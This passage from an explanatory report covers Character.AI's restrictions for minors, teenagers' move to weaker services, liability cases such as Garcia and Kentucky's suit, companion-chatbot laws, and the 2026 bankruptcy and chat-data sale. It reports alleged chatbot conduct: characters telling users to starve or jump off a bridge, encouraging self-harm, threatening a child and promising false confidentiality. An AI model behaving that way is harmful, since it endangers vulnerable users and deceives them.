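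| December 2024 | A separate model for users under 18, with parental controls promised for the following year |
| March 2025 | Parental Insights, a weekly summary of a teenager's activity |
| 29 October 2025 | Announcement that open-ended chat for under-18s would end, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime |
| 25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s |

The early measures let teenagers stay on the platform and were meant to make their chats milder. According to ConductAtlas, the model for teenagers also came with fewer characters. Parents could receive the weekly reports only if someone turned them on in the teenager's settings, so the feature was least likely to help a child who was hiding the app.

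In 2025, after most of these changes, ParentsTogether Action's testers posed as children and still recorded hundreds of harmful exchanges. The changes clearly didn't remove the problem. They may have reduced it, but the test had no earlier round for comparison.

The November ban was simpler because it stopped all characters from holding open-ended conversations with known minors. The platform didn't have to recognise a controlling boyfriend or a sexual reply. Teenagers could still use other features, such as Stories. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes Stories as a guided narrative in which users make choices, designed for everyone but especially for teenagers. Hwb still considers the platform's content unsuitable for under-18s because characters can use sexual or violent language.

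The effectiveness of a ban for minors depends on how well the platform can identify them. The Australian regulator eSafety questioned Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi about their safeguards. Most of the four relied on users to state their own age, according to Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks*. In a March 2026 report, eSafety concluded that the four platforms were failing to protect children from sexually explicit content. Most didn't direct users to support services when a chat turned to suicide or self-harm.

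### Where the teenagers went

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternative services after the ban, and small developers who went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched a platform called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

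The smaller services often had fewer safeguards. Many asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. The reporters found characters including an uncle who promised to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way" and another character who was looking for a suicide partner. On some sites, the developer could read private chats. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone, showed the reporters how he did this, although his site told users that their conversations were encrypted and private.

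Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the app AICHIKI with his wife, said they personally review flagged content. He had raised the app's minimum age from 13 to 16 but thought stronger age checks would drive users away. He is probably right, which gives every small service a reason to wait for the others to introduce stronger checks first.

None of this shows how many teenagers moved. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users. Minh Luong's OpenCharacter had about 100,000 by his count. He said people arrived almost immediately from Character.AI communities, but he collected no data on their ages. Even if every OpenCharacter user had come from a US Character.AI account registered to a minor, they would represent less than 5% of the 2.1 million such accounts. Larger uncensored platforms may have taken many more, and other teenagers may have stopped or lied about their age.

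Surveys don't yet show where teenagers who used Character.AI went after the ban. eSafety found that 5% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had ever used Character.AI, compared with 1% for Chai and 0.4% for Chub AI. These figures count anyone who had ever tried a service, so they don't track movement between services. Surveying the same teenagers before and after the ban could have shown where they went.

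Displacement to other services therefore did some harm, but how much is unknown. The ban would have done more harm than good only if enough teenagers moved, or the new services were bad enough, to outweigh the benefit to everyone who stopped. The available evidence doesn't come close to showing that, but it does show that the teenagers keenest to continue could easily find a worse service.

### Labels or removal

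One argument for labels is that many adults want these stories. Archive of Our Own has shown that a site can host disturbing fiction for years if readers know what they are opening. If Character.AI removed every possessive husband character, some users would move to a service with fewer limits, as Kieserman and colleagues expect users to do when filters become too strict. "You can't legislate demand out of people's habits," Cristina López G., a co-author of Graphika's report on harmful characters, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

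The comparison with fan fiction is imperfect because a character platform's own model writes most of the scene, which makes the company closer to a co-author than a library. Kieserman and colleagues make the same distinction, and they think Character.AI should explain more about how its model and safety controls work. The company is still responsible for its model's replies even if a volunteer has labeled the premise.

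Removing a character makes most sense when a user's agreement to the story offers little protection. An anorexia coach, for example, gives orders that a user can carry out on her own body, with or without a warning. Sexualised children are another clear case, and JanitorAI bans some content even when creators tag it carefully. There is less reason to remove a cold mafia husband who talks to adults, because the evidence that he harms them is thin, many of them chose him for his coldness, and they would certainly lose something if he were deleted. Labelling such characters accurately and recommending them cautiously seems better than removing them, at least until someone shows that they do lasting damage.

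A reader of fan fiction can skip a page without changing the rest of the story. Labels wouldn't give Jess an equivalent, because if she tells Rob to stop, the model may treat her words as dialogue and carry on. A platform could add a stop button outside the story that removes the last exchange from the prompt and tells the model to take the scene elsewhere. The platform could then count how often people press it for each character, and identify characters whose tags gave no warning.

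## Who is responsible for a user-written character

When Rob asks Jess for the fourth time who drove her home, Character.AI, Jess and the user who created him have all contributed to the question. The creator wrote that Rob keeps bringing up Sam. The company trained the model that produced the question and set the filter that allowed it, and Jess answered the first three times. If the exchange harms her, a court would have to decide how much each contribution counts, under law that mostly dates from when one person wrote a message and a website displayed it.

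### What each party controls

A character's creator writes the premise but doesn't control who chats with the character or what it replies. Whoever made the "Mafia Husband" character that threatened an 11-year-old girl may not have imagined the threat, and couldn't have known that a child would open the chat. A creator's responsibility is clearer when they write the harm into the character's definition, as with an anorexia coach written to insult people into starving.

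Many creators are probably children too, judging by the ages of users on Character.AI's Discord server. If creators had to pay damages for what their characters said, some of the defendants would be teenagers.

The company has the most control, because it can change the model, the filter and the age checks for every character at once. It also holds the character definitions, the chats and the ages users gave, so it can see patterns that no single creator can. If characters across the platform carry on after a user types "stop", one creator or one user is unlikely to be the cause.

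Because users can leave a chat or edit a character's messages, an adult who rewrites Rob's lines to make him more brutal is mainly responsible for the result, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a frightened 11-year-old.

### Whom users blame

Kieserman and colleagues found that Reddit users disagree about who is responsible for how a character behaves. Some blamed inexperienced creators, but creators complained that they had to work out by trial and error how the form they filled in affected the replies, and that characters derailed the role-play anyway.

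Some people blamed other users. One wondered who was teaching the chatbots about vorarephilia, a sexual interest in eating or being eaten, and another replied that the chatbots' learning from users made it worse. The suspicion has some basis, since users' ratings affect how a character replies.

Earlier research reviewed by Kieserman and colleagues suggests that blame depends on the setting. People tend to hold the company responsible when a customer-service bot misbehaves. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages in 2016, people in much of the public discussion blamed the bot or those provoking it. Replika users with relationship trouble tended to blame the developers, but Replika has no outside creators to blame.

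The researchers don't count how many Reddit users blamed each party, so the majority view is unknown.

### Hosting immunity

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a creator writes a defamatory description of a real teacher and Character.AI displays it, the company has a strong defence, so the teacher would have to sue the creator.

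It is harder to say whether Section 230 protects Character.AI from liability for the model's replies. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it, and Character.AI's own model writes the replies. During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the immunity, but the Court didn't decide the point.

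A company could argue that its model is only a tool that carries out what the creator and user want. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court asked whether the website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. If a character repeats a false accusation against a real person that its creator wrote into the definition, the creator supplied the unlawful part. If the definition only describes the character as jealous and the model generates the accusation, the unlawful part came from the model.

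Under that test, the company's protection weakens as the model adds more material that the character's creator didn't write. Most characters in Lee and Joseph's sample had a greeting and little else, so the model adds a great deal on Character.AI.

A claim can also avoid the immunity if it concerns what a company built instead of what it published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The best-known case against Character.AI also focused on design.

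### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the platform, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired the founders that August. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

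Garcia alleged that a manipulative, humanlike chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death (Dupré).

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. It compared the characters' replies to songs, films and games, noting that US courts had repeatedly rejected lawsuits blaming such works for a suicide. It relied on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to establish whose speech the replies were. Its motion did not include a defence under section 230, which would have required it to argue that the replies came from someone else.

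Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she made no finding about what had happened to Setzer. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold that the model's output was speech. The company had likened its product to protected media without explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

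Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others continue. These included claims against Google, one of which treated it as the maker of a component, although Google had argued that it didn't design or run Character.AI.

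For abusive scripts, the distinction between design and ideas matters more than the free-speech ruling. If Jess complained that Rob had taught her to put up with jealousy, her complaint would be about an idea in the story and would probably fail as a product claim. The creator's text would be central to that complaint, but it would be almost irrelevant if she complained about the app's design, for example that it gave her no reliable way to end a scene.

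In January 2026 the parties said they had agreed to settle, as had families with similar cases in other states. Harrison Dupré reports that the amount is undisclosed. The court dismissed *Garcia* in October, according to Jones. No jury decided whether the chats caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

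Consumer-protection law lets a state avoid much of the question of who wrote a character, because it concerns a company's own promises and practices. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas on 8 January 2026 (Kentucky Attorney General, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*). *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first brought by a state over chatbot harm.

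Kentucky accuses Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. According to Jones, the state also alleges that the company didn't get verifiable parental consent for children under 13 and concealed that it used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. Kentucky wants damages and a court order changing the company's practices, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

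In October 2026, Kentucky released some passages it had previously blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) summarises them from a Reuters report. In a 2025 chat, a character allegedly called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and told them to starve. Another allegedly encouraged a user thinking about self-harm. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre about a character that had mocked their mental health and told them to jump off a bridge.

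The state says that some of the people in these chats were children but doesn't give their ages. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't, but Character.AI had changed its safety measures by then. The published passages don't show whether creators had written these characters to be cruel.

That last gap may matter less to Kentucky than to a researcher. If the company advertised a safe platform while users were reporting replies like these, the advertising could be deceptive regardless of who made the characters nasty. The email may therefore be more useful to the state than the worse-sounding chats, because it bears on what the company knew.

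Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't automatically end the suit. A US bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Governments can usually keep enforcing consumer and safety laws during the pause, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy case. The pause also doesn't normally cover people sued alongside the company, such as the two founders.

### Other government action

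The Texas Attorney General opened investigations into Character.AI and fourteen other companies under two state laws on children's safety and data privacy. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. They asked for commitments to change by 16 January 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General.

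In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. None of these steps is a finding against Character.AI.

### What the rules require of platforms

California and New York have laws written for companion chatbots, while the UK and Australia mainly apply broader online safety rules. All four place the duties on the company that runs the service, not on the people who create individual characters. The table describes the US and UK laws as originally passed.

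| Rules | In force | Main duties towards minors | Main duties towards adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human; take steps against sexual images and against telling a minor to have sex | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
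| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | The same as for adults | Remind users that they aren't talking to a human; have a procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Main duties from 2025 | Keep children away from pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; protect them from bullying and violent content | Assess the risk of illegal content and remove it |
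| Australia's industry codes on age-restricted material | March 2026 for AI companions | Use age checks to keep children away from sexual, very violent and self-harm content | Few limits on legal content |

California's law also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user would have to show that the operator had broken one of the law's fairly narrow rules and that this had injured them, but not that the character was a defective product.

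In November 2024 Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, told companies that the Act covers services where users create chatbots and make them available to others. It treats what those chatbots produce as user-generated content. Calling Rob's words somebody else's content therefore brings Character.AI under the Act, whereas in the United States it would help protect the company from a lawsuit.

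These rules have large gaps even for minors. The UK's strictest duties on pornography exclude text-only content, which is most of what a character platform produces, although a platform may still have to address written sexual content as a broader risk to children. California's rule on sexual content covers images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. A written sex scene between a teenager's character and a mafia husband doesn't clearly fit either category.

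### Abusive scripts between adults

If Jess is an adult, most of these rules don't apply, even if Rob monitors her, isolates her and makes her apologise. California and New York would require the platform to respond if she mentioned suicide. New York would also require the platform to remind her that Rob isn't human, although she already knows this. Neither state's law prohibits Rob from asking about Sam.

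The UK comes closest, at least on paper, because the Online Safety Act lists controlling or coercive behaviour as a priority offence, and a possessive boyfriend script follows the pattern of that offence. But a platform has to treat content as illegal only if it amounts to an offence, and Rob is a character, not a person who can commit one. If a man used a chatbot to write controlling messages to his wife, the ordinary law would apply to him.

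The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a child's or an adult's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A mafia husband character who threatens a fictional wife is unlikely to fall under this ban. A companion that threatens suicide when the user tries to leave is closer, because the threat is directed at what the user does outside the story. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposeful and the harm significant.

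Consumer law might apply to a character that makes quarrels cost the user money, like the BIMOBIMO boyfriend who kept blocking his user. If a company designed its characters to do this without telling users, a regulator could try to treat it as an unfair sales practice. Nothing in that user's interview shows that BIMOBIMO did this.

The American gap has a constitutional reason. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that the games were protected speech and noted that readers had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969. States have more freedom to keep sexual material from minors. A legislator who wants a law to survive in court therefore has a good reason to regulate sex, self-harm and disclosure rather than cruel boyfriend characters.

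On present evidence, it seems right to leave the content of adult fiction unregulated, but a law could still require every platform to provide a working stop button. Regulators would not have to judge the story, and the rule would apply equally to every character.

The gap is more worrying for a 14-year-old. Rob never shouts, mentions sex or encourages self-harm, so all four sets of rules would probably allow him. In the UK, a lawyer might argue that a boyfriend character who is degrading enough counts as bullying content, but Rob's questions are too mild for that.

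### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In a court application the next day, the company listed its high costs first, then potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents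 Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) says that legal costs contributed, but that the filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without them.

The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that liability for harmful characters can put a platform out of business. A profitable company might have paid the same settlements and survived. The bankruptcy does show a limit to suing platforms, because a company that runs out of money can't fully compensate people, however responsible it is.

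On 14 October, two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice about "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the notice as a reservation of rights, not yet an objection. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said he didn't want personal information sold "to the highest bidder" in the process (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026).

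### The bids

Disney made the opening bid for some of the assets, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. Disney had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 over characters based on Disney films, according to Koebler.

On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the platform itself, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The name seems to be a joke about the stock phrases of Character.AI's characters. Hong reports that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy. According to Harrison Dupré, the company named the backer after pressure from the court. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

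Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. It won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won its part for $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

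According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. Anyone harmed by a character before the sale would then generally have to seek money from what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors. The two bids total about $52 million and the debts are more than $50 million, so there may be little left for such claims.

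If the court approves the sale, Smirks and Pangs will acquire the characters along with the platform and will decide how strictly to filter "Cold Mafia Husband". As the new owner, it would still be responsible for what it does with them. The states objected that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

### The dispute over chat histories

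The sale originally covered the data of Character.AI's US accounts, including the 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong reports that the sale included private chats, IP addresses, location-related data and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The proposed agreement didn't restrict how the buyer could use or resell the information.

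By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. Its members argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell this information and that state law barred the sale. They asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from any sale.

These chats may be unusually revealing. They could include a user's captivity fantasies or attempts to replay past abuse, stored with details that help identify that user. Other users may have treated a "therapist" character as a confidential adviser. Jones describes one that promised to keep anything a tester shared "just between you and me".

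The company replied that this wasn't a sale to a data buyer, because users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts, characters and chats. It also said that the accounts of users under 18, and the associated data, would not transfer to Smirks and Pangs (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). That is a large concession, but it doesn't meet all of the states' demands.

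The states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but the company's promise, as worded, covers the accounts of people who are minors now. Someone who role-played at 15 in 2023 is an adult in December 2026, so those chats could transfer unless the final terms exclude them. The chats of a child who gave a false age, and whom the company never identified as a minor, could also transfer.

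Excluding accounts also doesn't change the models being sold, which the company trained partly on users' chats. Jones argues that a model may retain personal information after the company deletes the original text, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. A stronger remedy has some precedent. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission's case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo ended with an order to destroy children's data and any models built from it.

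Destroying Character.AI's models would protect users' privacy better than deleting accounts, but it would remove much of what the buyer is paying for and leave less money for creditors, possibly including people with claims for harm. It might also close the platform to adult users. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and which consents applied. If those records are reliable, the court might be able to separate models trained on minors' chats from the rest.

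The US Trustee, a federal official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November as an independent ombudsman to examine the consequences for users' privacy. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them by the end of the month.
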